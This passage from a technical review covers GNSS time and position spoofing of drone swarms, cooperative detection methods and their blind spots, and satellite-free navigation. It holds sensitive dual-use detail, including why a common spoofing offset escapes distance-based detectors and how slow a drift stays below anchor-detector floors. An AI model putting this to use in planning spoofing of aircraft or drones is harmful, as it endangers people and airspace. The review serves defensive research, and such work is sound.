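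Temperature and vibration also affect real clocks, and there seem to be few published measurements of holdover on small drones. *UAV-Based Demonstration of Alternative PNT at X-Band* mentions predicting the time from past GPS data and a model of the clock, but the drones in that experiment got the time from GPS receivers.

### Radio slots and timed manoeuvres

Radios that share a channel often take turns, each transmitting in its own time slot. If the gap between slots is one millisecond and two radios' clocks drift in opposite directions at 10 microseconds per second each, the gap closes in 50 seconds. The radios' transmissions then overlap, and both messages may be lost. Radios that synchronise to a signal from one member of the group avoid this problem, even when satellite time is wrong.

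A drone that communicates over a mobile network also depends on clocks on the ground. Many 5G networks send and receive on the same frequency at alternating times, so neighbouring base stations must switch together. *GNSS Spoofing Detection in TDD Networks* (2026) explains that a master clock often takes its time from satellites and passes it to many stations. Spoofing the master clock therefore gives all of them a false time, and the network's standard management system has no alarm for this. The paper proposes comparing timing drift across stations that share a master clock to distinguish spoofing from faulty equipment.

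*Design and Evaluation of Next-Generation Cellular Networks* (2026) reports a test in which interference with a network's timing messages made clocks drift apart and a base station fail completely. The interference was not with satellite signals, but the result shows how badly such a network can fail without a shared time.

Manoeuvres planned by the clock can tolerate larger errors. Suppose two drones flying at 20 metres per second are to pass the same point two seconds apart, which leaves 40 metres between them. If the second drone's clock is two seconds ahead, both drones arrive at once. If both clocks are wrong by the same amount, the gap remains, but the pair may meet other traffic that uses the correct time.

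Hünerbein and Lange (2018) proposed a way to synchronise drones for safe group flight. Tests of spoofing have concentrated on position rather than time. *Safety Constrained Multi-UAV Time Coordination* (2020) simulates drones that must arrive simultaneously, but the spoofing changes a drone's position, not its clock. Yao and colleagues also falsified only positions.

### False time outside the laboratory

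The best field evidence comes from airliners. The GPS Spoofing Workgroup (2024) found that aircraft clocks had jumped to past dates or far into the future, which affected the text messages between pilots and controllers. One messaging system, ATN, compares the aircraft's time with the ground's, rejects messages that seem too old or from the future, and may end the connection. Another, FANS, doesn't compare the times and keeps working, although an optional monitor may mark messages as late.

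Checking timestamps protects against old or recorded messages, but when the clock is false, the check also blocks good ones. Without the check, communication continues, but stale data can get through. The GPS Spoofing Workgroup advises crews to switch the aircraft clock to its internal source where possible.

In Reuters' *GPS spoofers 'hack time' on commercial airlines, researchers say* (2024), Ken Munro of the security firm Pen Test Partners describes a more serious case. An airliner's clocks jumped forward by years, the aircraft lost its encrypted communications, and engineers needed weeks to reset its systems. Munro didn't name the airline.

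EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a bulletin from the EU's aviation safety agency, lists wrong clocks, disturbed fuel calculations and discarded messages among the effects of interference. It advises crews to compare satellite time with other time sources. Those sources need protection too, because an attacker can also forge ordinary internet and Wi-Fi time messages, as *Authenticated time for detecting GNSS attacks* (2022) points out.

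Having another source of time doesn't help if the software ignores it. In a 2017 incident that Spirent (2018) describes, phones in an exhibition hall accepted a false date of January 2014, which disrupted email and text messages. The hall's mobile coverage and Wi-Fi could have exposed the error.

Cars that broadcast their position and time to each other are a closer parallel to a group of drones. In *Emerging attacks on VANET security based on GPS time spoofing*, Bittl, Gonzalez and colleagues (2015) found that false GPS time made the times and positions in these messages unreliable and could severely disrupt communication between cars. They also assessed whether the attacks were practical on real car radio hardware. The study is more than a decade old, and cars can slow down and stop in ways that many drones can't.

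Most other research on false time concerns fixed equipment. *Real-Time Rejection and Mitigation of Time Synchronization Attacks* (2018) explains that in a power grid, a wrong timestamp looks like a wrong phase of the alternating current. In *Rejection of Smooth GPS Time Synchronization Attacks via Sparse Techniques*, Schmidt, Lee and colleagues (2021) detect even smooth changes by looking for brief spikes in how the clock error and its rate change. Their method left average errors of roughly 40 nanoseconds with one receiver and 150 with another, equivalent to about 12 and 46 metres. That precision matters for power grids and base stations, but working out the age of a message requires far less.

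### What a learned policy receives

False time can leave a learned policy with old data even when new messages arrive. Suppose A's software keeps whichever message from B has the latest timestamp. If B's clock goes back 74 seconds, as in Tjark's log, every new message looks older than the one A has stored. A then uses the same position for B for 74 seconds, while B flies almost 1.5 kilometres at 20 metres per second. The same can happen on recovery, when a clock that was too far ahead returns to the correct time.

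A step can also corrupt a speed estimate. If B moves 2 metres between messages sent 0.1 seconds apart, its speed is 20 metres per second. A half-second step forward in B's clock between the two messages makes the interval look like 0.6 seconds and the speed like 3.3 metres per second. A half-second step back gives −5 metres per second, as if B were flying backwards. The error lasts only one interval, but its effect on a policy with memory may last longer.

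Rejecting a drone's messages can hide that drone from the policy. In the delivery simulation by Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, each neighbour has its own row in the policy's input. If software leaves out the row of a drone whose messages it has rejected, the policy gets the same input as when no drone is there. A separate marker for missing data would help only if the policy had been trained with it.

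No published experiment appears to have tested a learned drone group with false satellite time. The nearest experiments concern ordinary delay. *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed MARL* (2026) defines an observation delay of $k$ steps to mean that the agent's observation at step $t$ comes from the state at step $t-k$. Unlike such a delay, a false timestamp changes only the age the software calculates for the data, not their real age.

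Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rainbow Delay Compensation*, gave each part of an agent's observation its own delay in simulated games. When they trained a standard method with these delays, its win rate fell close to zero in two of three StarCraft scenarios. To correct for this, they used a network that reconstructs the current observation from past observations, past actions and a list of the delays. One version moves the data forward one step at a time to the present. In some tasks, the corrected policies performed as well as a policy trained and tested without delay.

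The list of delays is accurate in these games. On a drone it might come from timestamps, and with steps of 0.1 seconds, a half-second clock error would add or remove five steps of correction. The correction network could then move a neighbour's data to the wrong moment, even if it works well with true delays. The policies without the correction network also did worse at short delays that their training hadn't included, so training on old data doesn't guarantee good behaviour with fresh data.

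*Communication Gain and Delay Cost Under Cross-Timestep Delays* (Gao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't use message ages. Each agent sends a summary of its past and predicted observations, so that the message is still useful when it arrives one to five steps later. On one StarCraft map, the method's win rate fell from 92% with the mildest delays to 73% with the harshest. The win rate of CoDe, an earlier method that receives the correct ages, fell from 33% to 25%. The methods differ in many other ways, and Gao and colleagues used their own version of CoDe, so the comparison doesn't show that ages are useless.

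This approach might be less vulnerable to false time because the policy never uses a message's age. However, when several messages from one sender arrive together, the simulation keeps the one sent last, and a real drone would have to work out which one that is. A counter in each message would show the order without a clock, but not how long the latest message took to arrive.

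## Can a group detect spoofing by comparing positions?

Drones can measure the shape of their formation without satellites. Inter-drone ranging, often by ultra-wideband radio, times short pulses between two drones and converts the travel time into a distance. A cooperative check compares that distance with the one implied by the drones' reported positions. If drone $i$ reports $z_i$, drone $j$ reports $z_j$ and the radios measure $d_{ij}$, the simplest version raises an alarm when

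$$\Big|\,\|z_i-z_j\|-d_{ij}\,\Big| > \theta$$

The designer sets the threshold $\theta$ above the normal errors of both measurements.

Drone B is again 20 metres east of drone A. If only B's reported position is offset, by 10 metres to the east, the reported distance between the drones is 30 metres, but their radios measure 20. After the drones move to bring the reported distance back to 20 metres, the radios measure 10, so the difference is still 10 metres. If a single transmitter instead makes every receiver report the same point, the reported distance is about zero, while the radios measure the original 20 metres.

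The difference also depends on the direction of the offset. If B's offset is 10 metres to the north, the reported distance is $\sqrt{20^2+10^2}$, or 22.4 metres, and the difference is only 2.4 metres. A comparison with a third drone to the north or south of B would reveal nearly all of the offset, so the check works best with neighbours in several directions.

In 2016, Jansen, Tippenhauer and Pöpper built the first working check of this kind, using several GPS receivers, and tested it with real and spoofed signals. They found that the receivers can be placed much closer together than earlier work had suggested, because nearby receivers share some errors, which cancel when their positions are compared.

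### Finding the drone with the false position

A mismatch between A and B doesn't show which is wrong, so a group needs more comparisons. *SwarmRaft* (2025) describes a vote in which a drone counts as faulty if its reported position conflicts with most of the measured distances. The group then replaces the reported position with one calculated from the drone's distances to the others. With $n$ drones, the method tolerates $f$ false positions as long as $n \ge 2f+1$, so a group of five can correct two.

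Bi and colleagues test the whole group at once. Their program looks for any set of positions that fits both the reports and the measured distances. If none exists, at least one report must be false. The program finds the false reports by starting with drones whose data agree and adding the suspects back, checking each time whether a solution still exists. In simulations with several independent false reports, the method missed more of them and wrongly flagged more drones whose reports were correct as the number of false reports grew.

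Both methods assume that most of the drones have correct positions. This is reasonable when one receiver is faulty, but not when interference covers a wide area. Suppose three of five drones have the same 30-metre offset. Each of the two correct drones conflicts with three of its four neighbours, while each spoofed drone conflicts with only two. A majority vote therefore flags the correct drones, and recalculating their positions from the other three gives them the false offset as well.

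### Why a common offset is invisible

When all the drones have the same offset, there is no conflict to find. Consider any detector that uses only the differences between reported positions, $z_i-z_j$, and the measured distances, $d_{ij}$. If spoofing adds the same offset $b$ to every report, the differences become

$$(z_i+b)-(z_j+b) = z_i-z_j$$

The offset moves the whole formation without changing its shape, so the measured distances stay the same too. The detector's inputs and output are therefore the same as they would be without spoofing. More drones, more precise radios or a neural network can't change this. The same is true if $b$ grows over time.

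Park and Yoo confirmed this in simulation in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (August 2026). Their default group was eight drones flying in a grid for 80 seconds, with 5 metres between neighbours. After 20 seconds, all the reported positions began to drift together. Park and Yoo reproduced the detector by Bi and colleagues and set it to raise a false alarm on 5% of normal flights. At drift rates of 5 to 20 centimetres per second, it raised an alarm on one flight out of 60 (1.7%).

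The alarm rate was below the false-alarm rate, but this doesn't mean that spoofing suppresses alarms. A detector that gets no information about the offset should raise about three false alarms in 60 flights, and by chance it will raise one or none about a fifth of the time.

### How close real spoofing comes

Real spoofing distorts the formation at least slightly, which the check can measure. In Park and Yoo's simulations, the distance check detected spoofing that stretched a formation of eight drones by 0.2% per second. With 32 drones, it detected a stretch of 0.05% per second.

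*GNSS-WASP* (Tibaldo, Sathaye and colleagues, 2025) shows that the distortion can be much smaller than this. The system uses a separate transmitter for each satellite, so receivers in different places still compute different positions. In the paper's example, two receivers are 50 metres apart, and each has a normal error of up to 5 metres. The reported distance between them is 40 to 60 metres without spoofing, and at most 10 metres when a single transmitter spoofs both. If GNSS-WASP adds 4 metres to the distance, the range becomes 44 to 64 metres, which mostly overlaps with the normal one. The researchers tested the system on commercial receivers through cables, because broadcasting the signals would have been illegal and possibly dangerous.

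Repeated measurements help because random errors average out while the distortion remains. Tibaldo and colleagues simulated four receivers in a square with 100-metre sides, and combining measurements over one second clearly improved detection. But waiting for more measurements delays the alarm, and the distortion changes as satellites and drones move, so it doesn't always accumulate across measurements. Reflections from buildings can also cause steady errors that resemble spoofing.

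Smaller formations have less distortion to measure. Park and Yoo started with the GNSS-WASP cable test, which recorded an average error of 0.97 metres at 1,000 metres from the centre of the affected area. They scaled this error down in proportion to distance. For drones 5 metres apart, the result was a few millimetres, and the distance check detected nothing beyond its usual false alarms. The scaling is open to question because the two receivers in the cable test were only about 10 metres apart. Scaling by that separation would make the error about 100 times larger, but the check also failed at that level.

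### Comparing with an absolute anchor

A common offset becomes visible as soon as one drone has an absolute anchor, a source of absolute position that doesn't depend on GNSS. It could be a camera that recognises known landmarks, or a radio that measures distances to fixed beacons. If the anchor on drone $i$ gives $a_i = p_i + e_i$, where $e_i$ is the anchor's own error, then

$$z_i - a_i = (p_i+b)-(p_i+e_i) = b-e_i$$

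The difference cancels the true position and leaves the offset. Park and Yoo's anchor detector takes the median size of this difference across all anchored drones and raises an alarm when the median exceeds a threshold. In their simulations, it separated spoofed flights from normal ones perfectly at drift rates of 5 and 20 centimetres per second, but less reliably at 2.

The detector misses slower drifts because anchors drift too. Suppose an anchor's error can grow at a rate of up to $\gamma$ during a flight of length $T$. Even without spoofing, the difference can reach $\gamma T$, so the threshold has to be at least that high. Spoofing starts at time $t_s$ and makes the offset grow at rate $v$. In the worst case the anchor drifts in the same direction and hides part of the offset, so the difference at the end of the flight is $v(T-t_s)-\gamma T$. It exceeds the threshold only if

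$$v(T-t_s)-\gamma T > \gamma T \quad\Longrightarrow\quad v > \frac{2\gamma}{1-t_s/T}$$

The anchor's drift counts twice, once because it raises the threshold and once because it hides part of the offset. Random anchor errors add a further term. With spoofing that began a quarter of the way through the flight, the formula gives $2/(1-0.25)$, or 2.67 times the anchor's drift rate. Park and Yoo measured a detection floor, the slowest growth the detector could find, of

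$$v^* \approx 2.66\,\gamma + 1.3\ \text{cm/s}$$

| Anchor drift | Detection floor | Offset after 60 seconds at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.3 cm/s | 0.8 m |
| 1 cm/s | 4.0 cm/s | 2.4 m |
| 3 cm/s | 9.3 cm/s | 5.6 m |

The match between 2.66 and 2.67 is closer than the data can support. The fit uses only five drift rates, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.09 to 3.23. The extra 1.3 centimetres per second applies to random anchor errors of about half a metre, the only error level in the fit. The floor limits how fast an offset can grow unnoticed, but not how large it can become on a longer flight.

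A detector that uses the whole record can do better than one that checks a single threshold. Park and Yoo fitted the differences with a steady anchor drift plus a second drift that starts at an unknown moment. The fit estimated when the spoofing started to within 0.4 to 3.4 seconds on average, and its rate to within 0.2 to 0.5 centimetres per second. It needs at least about ten seconds of flight before the spoofing begins to separate the two drifts.

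### Recovering the true positions

Anchors on some of the drones can also correct the positions of the rest. The method turns the table of measured distances into a map of the formation. This map has the right shape, but its location and orientation are arbitrary and it may be a mirror image. The method then moves, rotates and, if necessary, flips the map until the anchored drones match their anchor positions, which gives every drone an absolute position.

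One anchor is enough to detect a common offset, and two fix the orientation. To rule out the mirror image, the method needs three anchored drones that aren't in a straight line.

Park and Yoo tested the recovery with eight simulated drones running ArduPilot's real flight software, four of them with anchors. Spoofing shifted the whole group by about 10.1 metres, and ArduPilot's built-in alarms never went off in 20 runs. The recovered positions had a median error of 0.33 metres for the drones with anchors and 0.39 metres for those without.

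In a separate test, the anchors used computer-generated camera images of coloured landmarks, which stayed in view throughout. After a shift of 3.2 metres, the recovered positions of the drones without anchors were off by 7.1 centimetres. Beyond about 4 metres, the camera's error rose sharply as landmarks left its field of view.

The results depend heavily on the number of anchors. With only three anchors in a group of 16, the drones far from the anchors had errors of 14.5 metres, and in a group of 128 the errors were 37.2 metres. The calculation also runs on one computer that needs data from the whole group. The version that tolerates false anchors took 139 milliseconds per update for 64 drones, which is too slow for ten updates a second.

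That version tries every set of three anchors and keeps the alignment that agrees with the most anchors. When a quarter of the anchors were false, it kept the median error at 0.76 metres, compared with 5.4 metres for an ordinary fit. Neither method worked when half the anchors were false.

Errors that all the anchors share are harder to deal with. If every anchor is wrong by the same vector $e$, for instance because all the cameras use the same misaligned map, the difference on every drone is $b-e$. Comparing anchors with each other can't reveal $e$, for the same reason that comparing drones can't reveal $b$. In one simulation, detection fell from 100% to 17% when the anchors failed together 10% of the time, a much sharper drop than when they failed independently. Adding an anchor of a different type allowed Park and Yoo to tell, in all 40 trials, whether the satellite positions or the original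 anchors were wrong.

### The curve of a nearby signal

A second paper by Park and Yoo, from November 2026, describes a way to detect GNSS-WASP without anchors, using the pseudoranges from which each receiver calculates its position. A radio signal spreads out as a sphere, so its front is curved. After 20,000 kilometres, the front of a satellite's signal is practically flat across a group of drones, but a signal from a few kilometres away still has a noticeable curve.

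Suppose a transmitter is at distance $d$ from the centre of the group, and a drone is at distance $q$ from the centre, at right angles to the signal's direction. The signal's extra path to that drone is

$$\sqrt{d^2+q^2}-d \approx \frac{q^2}{2d}$$

In a group 90 metres wide, the drones at the edge are 45 metres from the centre. With a transmitter 5 kilometres away, the extra path is $45^2/10{,}000$ metres, or about 20 centimetres. For a real satellite, it is a small fraction of a millimetre. A spoofer can't remove this difference by delaying the signal, because a delay affects all the drones equally.

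Twenty centimetres is less than the assumed random error of a single pseudorange, 30 centimetres, so the test combines many measurements. With 16 drones, eight satellites and one reading per second, a ten-second window contains 1,280 pseudoranges. A shift that is the same for all satellites cannot be distinguished from the receiver's unknown clock error, so the test can use only the differences between satellites. It therefore works better when the satellites are spread across the sky than when they are bunched overhead.

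Turning gives the test more evidence. Receivers also measure the Doppler shift, the change in a signal's frequency that shows how fast the distance to its source is changing. In straight flight, all the drones have the same velocity, and if the transmitters move with the group, the Doppler shifts add no evidence. When the formation turns, drones on opposite sides move in different directions, and their Doppler shifts show the effect of a nearby transmitter.

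The table gives the share of ten-second windows in which the test raised an alarm, for 16 drones in a formation 90 metres wide. In turns, the drones turned at 5 degrees per second. The ordinary receiver measured speed to within about 5 centimetres per second and the precise one to within 5 millimetres per second. The ranges cover two times of day, when the satellites were in different positions, and, for straight flight, both receivers.

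| Flight and receiver | Transmitters at 2 km | At 5 km | At 10 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 100% | 13–60% | 0–3% |
| Turning, ordinary Doppler | 100% | 47–86% | 0–4% |
| Turning, precise Doppler | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the same simulated data at 5 kilometres, the checks that Tibaldo and colleagues proposed detected at most 5% of windows. Widening the group improves detection quickly, because the extra path grows with the square of the width. For a group 300 metres across, the extra path would be 2.25 metres at the edge. In straight flight, using Galileo as well as GPS raised the median detection rate over a day from 52% to 91%.

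This test depends only on how close the transmitters are, whereas the anchor detector depends on how fast the offset grows. When Park and Yoo simulated an offset that grew from zero at 1 metre per second, the test raised an alarm within a minute in 96 to 100% of runs. In a turn with precise Doppler, the alarm took about 1.5 seconds. These runs used the more favourable of the two times of day.

Detecting spoofing in straight flight looks much less promising if receiver errors persist from one second to the next. An error that stays constant through the window resembles the steady pattern left by a nearby transmitter. When errors persisted for two seconds or more, the original test raised false alarms in 88 to 100% of normal windows. A corrected version brought false alarms back to their usual rate, but it detected only 0 to 12% of spoofed windows in straight flight at 5 kilometres. It still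 detected 100% in turning flight with precise Doppler. All these results come from simulation, and nobody has measured how long these errors persist in the small receivers drones carry.

An exact common offset would still escape this test.

### Alarm, identification and recovery

A single drone can also raise an alarm from its own sensors. In the earlier example of a hovering drone, a steady drift kept every innovation too small for the filter to reject, but the innovations stayed at about 2.5 metres instead of returning to zero. Park and Yoo wrote a monitor that smooths the innovations over time so that lasting errors stand out. On recorded simulated flights, it detected every drift of 1 centimetre per second or faster, but only one in ten at 0.5 centimetres per second. It also raised a false alarm on one of ten normal flights.

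The methods differ most in what they provide beyond the alarm.

| Method | Raises an alarm | Identifies the affected drones | Recovers true positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported positions and measured distances | if offsets differ between drones | if most reports are correct | if most reports are correct |
| Monitor of innovations | if the offset grows fast enough | each drone tests only itself | no |
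| Curved-signal test | if the transmitters are close enough | no, one result for the group | no |
| Anchors and measured distances | above the detection floor | if offsets exceed about 1.5 m | with at least three good anchors, not in a line |

### What should a policy do after an alarm alone?

A spoofing alarm without a corrected position can show that the policy's coordinates are unreliable, but it doesn't provide the information needed to correct them. Abima, Bashir and colleagues, in *A survey on GNSS spoofing attacks on UAV swarms*, describe a gap between detecting an attack and responding to it effectively in real time. None of the detection studies above tested how a learned policy should respond.

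A drone that uses satellite positioning to hover will move with the spoofed signal. In one of Park and Yoo's simulations, a drone moved 5.6 metres while its reported position stayed still. The drone would have to hover using a camera or inertial sensors instead. Landing ends the problem only if the ground below is suitable, and a drone that doesn't know where it is can't check that on a map.

Switching to dead reckoning stops the offset from growing, but the starting position may already be wrong. If the offset grew at 4 centimetres per second for a minute before the alarm, dead reckoning begins with an error of 2.4 metres. With an estimate of when the spoofing started, the drone could recalculate its position from an earlier one, provided it had kept the sensor data. Without such an estimate, it is unclear how large a margin the policy should leave around mapped obstacles. The input filter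 by Zongo and Wei, for example, needs an assumed maximum error.

Measured distances between drones are still correct, so the group can stop steering towards coordinates but keep its spacing and prevent the drones from hitting each other. A camera can still show nearby obstacles.

The response also has to suit the false-alarm rate. Park and Yoo set the curved-signal test to raise at most one false alarm in 512 windows, or about one every 85 minutes of flight if the windows are consecutive and last ten seconds each. Landing the whole group at each alarm would be disruptive. A formation turn is much less disruptive and can help confirm the alarm, since turning improves detection, but the group needs enough open space to turn safely.

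To make a learned policy respond to an alarm in any of these ways, its designers would have to include the alarm in its observations and train it on flights with both real and false alarms. Alternatively, they could hand control to a separate set of rules when an alarm occurs.

The drones also need to switch position sources at the same time. If A switches to a correct position from its camera while B still uses a false satellite position, their offsets no longer cancel, and the two drones face the same danger as at the edge of a spoofed area.

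## What can replace satellite navigation?

A drone that detects spoofing still needs another source of position. Dead reckoning can provide one, but its error grows until something corrects it. Map matching and terrain-referenced navigation get an absolute position by comparing the ground below with stored data. Their error doesn't grow with flight time, but they need distinctive ground and good data. Most practical systems therefore combine dead reckoning with absolute fixes.

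### Inertial dead reckoning

An inertial measurement unit contains accelerometers and gyroscopes. The gyroscopes measure how fast the drone is turning, and the software adds up their readings to get the drone's attitude. It uses the attitude to convert the accelerometer readings into north, east and vertical components and to remove gravity. It then adds up acceleration to get velocity, and velocity to get position.

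Sensor errors go through the same sums. A bias is an error that stays the same from one reading to the next. As *AI-IMU Dead-Reckoning* (2019) notes, an accelerometer bias of $\epsilon$ produces a position error after $t$ seconds of about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\epsilon\,t^2$$

An uncorrected accelerometer bias of one thousandth of gravity (0.0098 metres per second squared) causes a position error of about 18 metres after one minute. The error grows with the square of time, so after ten minutes it is about 1.8 kilometres.

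Gyroscope errors act less directly, but the U.S. Air Force Academy's *Inertial Error Growth and State Propagation* calls them more dangerous. If the software's estimate of "down" is tilted by a small angle $\theta$, the software subtracts gravity in slightly the wrong direction, which leaves a false horizontal acceleration of about $g\theta$. A tilt of only 0.06 degrees has the same effect as the accelerometer bias above. A gyroscope bias makes the tilt grow steadily, so the position error grows with the cube of time.

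| Time without correction | Accelerometer bias of 0.001 g | Gyroscope bias of 10 degrees per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.5 m | 0.1 m |
| 1 minute | 18 m | 17 m |
| 10 minutes | 1.8 km | 17 km |

Better attitude estimates can greatly reduce position error. *An introduction to inertial navigation* (Woodman, 2007) describes a system of small, cheap sensors whose average position error exceeded 150 metres after 60 seconds. Adding magnetometers, which help with attitude, cut the error to around 5 metres. Sensors have improved since then, but their errors still add up in the same way.

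Over longer flights, the curve of the Earth limits the error from an accelerometer bias. When the calculated position moves the wrong way, the calculated direction of "down" turns with it, because "down" points to the Earth's centre. The resulting false acceleration pushes the error back, and the error swings to and fro with a period of 84.4 minutes, the Schuler period $T$:

$$\frac{\epsilon R}{g}\left(1-\cos\frac{2\pi t}{T}\right)$$

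$R$ is the Earth's radius. At ten minutes, this formula differs from the simple one by only about 5%. With a bias of 0.001 g, the error peaks at 12.7 kilometres after 42 minutes, so this limit is of little use to a small drone. *Fine-structure Raman interferometry with metastable barium for magnetically resilient inertial sensing* (2026) derives a much stricter requirement for long-term navigation, a bias of about 80 millionths of a metre per second squared. By the formula above, that would keep the peak error near 100 metres.

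Inertial error grows with time, so a drift rate given per kilometre holds only for a particular speed. A faster weapon with the same sensors would drift less than the 2 kilometres per 100 kilometres given earlier for Russian long-range weapons.

### Visual-inertial odometry

Visual-inertial odometry adds a camera to the inertial sensors. A program picks out distinctive features in one image, such as the corners of roofs, and finds them again in the next. How far each feature shifts depends on how the camera moved and how far away the feature is. By tracking many features over several images, the program can work out the camera's motion and the layout of the scene together.

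A single camera can't measure the scale of that motion. A feature $X$ metres to the side and $Z$ metres ahead appears in the image at

$$u = f\,\frac{X}{Z}$$

where $f$ is the focal length. Doubling both distances leaves $u$ unchanged, so flying 1 metre past a tree 10 metres away looks the same as flying 2 metres past a tree 20 metres away and twice as large. The accelerometer resolves this because it measures in metres per second squared. If the images imply twice the acceleration that the accelerometer measured, the assumed scale is twice too large. Two cameras a known distance apart can also provide the scale.

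The result is still dead reckoning, because every image and inertial reading would be the same if the drone and the whole landscape were moved 30 metres east or turned around a vertical axis. The drone can use gravity to find which way is down, but not where it is or which way is north. *Radar-Inertial Odometry For Computationally Constrained Aerial Navigation* (2026) shows the resulting drift in estimated position and heading for a similar method that uses radar instead of a camera. A heading error of one degree puts a drone 17 metres to the side after a kilometre.

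Visual-inertial odometry drifts mainly with distance flown, whereas inertial navigation drifts with time. A hovering drone that keeps the same features in view hardly drifts. A drone can also remove the accumulated error when it returns to a place it recognises, but this doesn't help on a one-way flight.

Werner, Čapek and colleagues (2025), in *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients*, measured drift on seven low-altitude flights of 0.8 to 1.4 kilometres, with a compass supplying the heading. The typical (root-mean-square) position error ranged from 8 to 53 metres, or roughly 0.6 to 4% of the distance flown. The method also depends on visible texture. D'Angelo, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Not Losing Your Way*, had a drone drop markers or mark walls when it had too few features to track. This cut position error by about 35% in corridor tests.

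### Map matching

Map matching compares camera images with stored satellite images or 3D maps. *Hierarchical Image Matching for UAV Absolute Visual Localization* (2025) describes a common design that begins with image retrieval. Before the flight, a neural network typically turns each tile of a satellite map into a list of numbers that describes its appearance. In flight, the network does the same with the camera image, and the program selects the tiles whose lists are most similar to the image's list.

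The program then aligns the image with each candidate tile by finding points that appear in both, such as road junctions, and calculating the shift, rotation and change of scale that best fit one over the other. Few points match if the tile is wrong. Because every pixel of the map has known coordinates, the alignment shows which piece of ground is in the picture, and the camera's height and tilt then give the drone's position. A one-degree error in the tilt moves the calculated position by about 1.7 metres at a height of 100 metres and about 17 metres at 1,000.

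*SatFix* (2026) estimates a drone's position and heading from a single image taken at a slant rather than straight down. It works only if the drone's region is already known. Knowing the region helps most methods, because a larger search area contains more places that look alike.

Terlizzi and Fathian (2026), in *Large-Scale Geometric Map-Based Localization of UAVs in GNSS-Denied Urban Environments*, measured how quickly performance falls as the search area grows. They counted a result as correct if it was within 100 metres of the true position. Of seven flights near Denver, their version of NetVLAD, an established retrieval network, located five correctly when it searched within 1 kilometre, two within 3 kilometres and none within 6.

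One method ignores appearance and uses the layout of buildings. A neural network marks the buildings in each image, and the program joins the images into one small map. It connects neighbouring buildings into triangles and describes each triangle, together with the three next to it, by 32 numbers for angles, size and building shape. Each triangle that resembles one in a public database of building outlines counts as a vote for a location. The program checks, building by building, the locations with the most votes and refines the best one.

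This method found the right place on all seven flights when searching within 9 kilometres, and on five when searching within 12 kilometres, where the database held up to 277,000 buildings. The final errors ranged from 4.3 to 40.7 metres, which includes some error from the consumer GPS used as the reference. However, with a search radius of 6 kilometres, the program needed an average of 39 selected images before it first ranked the right place at the top.

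Dead reckoning can shrink the search area. If a drone has drifted by at most 2 kilometres, it needs to search only within 2 kilometres of its estimated position. A good fix in turn limits how far the drone can drift before the next fix.

### Terrain-referenced navigation

Terrain-referenced navigation uses the height of the ground instead of its appearance. A radar altimeter measures the drone's clearance above the ground, and a barometer gives its altitude above sea level. Park and Bang (2025), in *Contours-Seeking Proposal Density Particle Filter and Resilient Terrain-Referenced Navigation*, write the measured clearance as

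$$y = h - h_{\text{map}}(L,\lambda) + e$$

where $h$ is the altitude, $h_{\text{map}}$ the height that a stored elevation map gives for latitude $L$ and longitude $\lambda$, and $e$ the combined error. Subtracting the clearance from the altitude gives the height of the ground below.

A single ground height does little to locate a drone, because every point on the same contour line has that height. A profile of several heights is much more distinctive. In this invented example, a drone measures four ground heights in metres, and the software compares them with three possible tracks on the map.

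| | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 120 | 135 | 128 | 140 | |
| Track A | 119 | 136 | 127 | 141 | 4 |
| Track B | 120 | 128 | 133 | 131 | 155 |
| Track C | 120 | 121 | 119 | 120 | 677 |

At the first point, tracks B and C fit better than A. After four points, A clearly fits best. The software needs dead reckoning to calculate the distance and direction between points.

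Several places often fit the measured heights equally well for a while, so many systems use a particle filter, which tracks a large number of possible positions, called particles. After each step, the filter moves every particle by the measured motion and compares the map height at its new position with the measured height. It then copies the particles that fit and drops those that don't. If inertial drift carries all the particles away from the true position, the filter may never recover it. Park and Bang's version nudges particles uphill or downhill towards ground at the measured height. In simulation, it kept working despite drift that the filter did not account for.

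| Method | What it measures | Position | How the error behaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inertial dead reckoning | acceleration and rotation | relative to the start | grows with the square or cube of time |
| Visual-inertial odometry | movement of image features, plus the above | relative to the start | grows mainly with distance |
| Map matching | camera image against a stored map | absolute | doesn't accumulate, but a false match can be far off |
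| Terrain-referenced navigation | profile of ground heights against an elevation map | absolute | doesn't accumulate, but depends on the relief |

### Dead reckoning between fixes

The state estimator can treat a fix from a map much like a GNSS position and correct its prediction with it. If $P$ is the variance (the squared standard deviation) of the predicted position and $V$ the variance of the fix, the fraction $K$ by which the estimate moves towards the fix is

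$$K = \frac{P}{P+V}, \qquad P_{\text{new}} = (1-K)\,P$$

Suppose dead reckoning is uncertain by 40 metres and a map fix by 20, so $K$ is 1,600/2,000, or 0.8. If the fix lies 50 metres east of the prediction, the estimate moves 40 metres east and its uncertainty falls to 18 metres, which is lower than that of either source alone. If each further stretch of flight adds another 40 metres of independent error, the uncertainty rises to about 44 metres before each fix and falls back to 18 after it. Without fixes, the uncertainty would reach 126 metres after ten stretches.

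Correcting only the position isn't enough. With the accelerometer bias of 0.001 g and a perfect position fix every 30 seconds, the position error just before the first fix is 4.4 metres. The fix doesn't correct the velocity, so the position error grows to 13 metres before the second fix and 22 before the third. The estimator avoids this by tracking how errors in position, velocity and sensor bias are related. When successive fixes lie farther east than predicted, it also corrects the velocity and its estimate of the bias.

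Berkane (2026) explains in *Tutorial on Aided Inertial Navigation Systems* that after a long period with few corrections, an ordinary extended Kalman filter's estimate can diverge as well as drift, because the filter relies on approximations that hold only while its errors are small. Berkane presents newer filters that reduce this problem by representing position, velocity and attitude as a single geometric object.

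Werner and colleagues combined odometry and position fixes on a drone that won a German competition for flight without satellite navigation. The drone had to stay below 25 metres, where rooftops and trees look very different than in satellite images. It therefore used lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, to build a height map up to 60 metres across. The software picked out height changes of more than 5 metres, mostly from buildings and trees, and looked for the same pattern in public elevation data. A particle filter merged the results with the camera-based odometry and took the centre of the largest cluster of particles as the drone's position.

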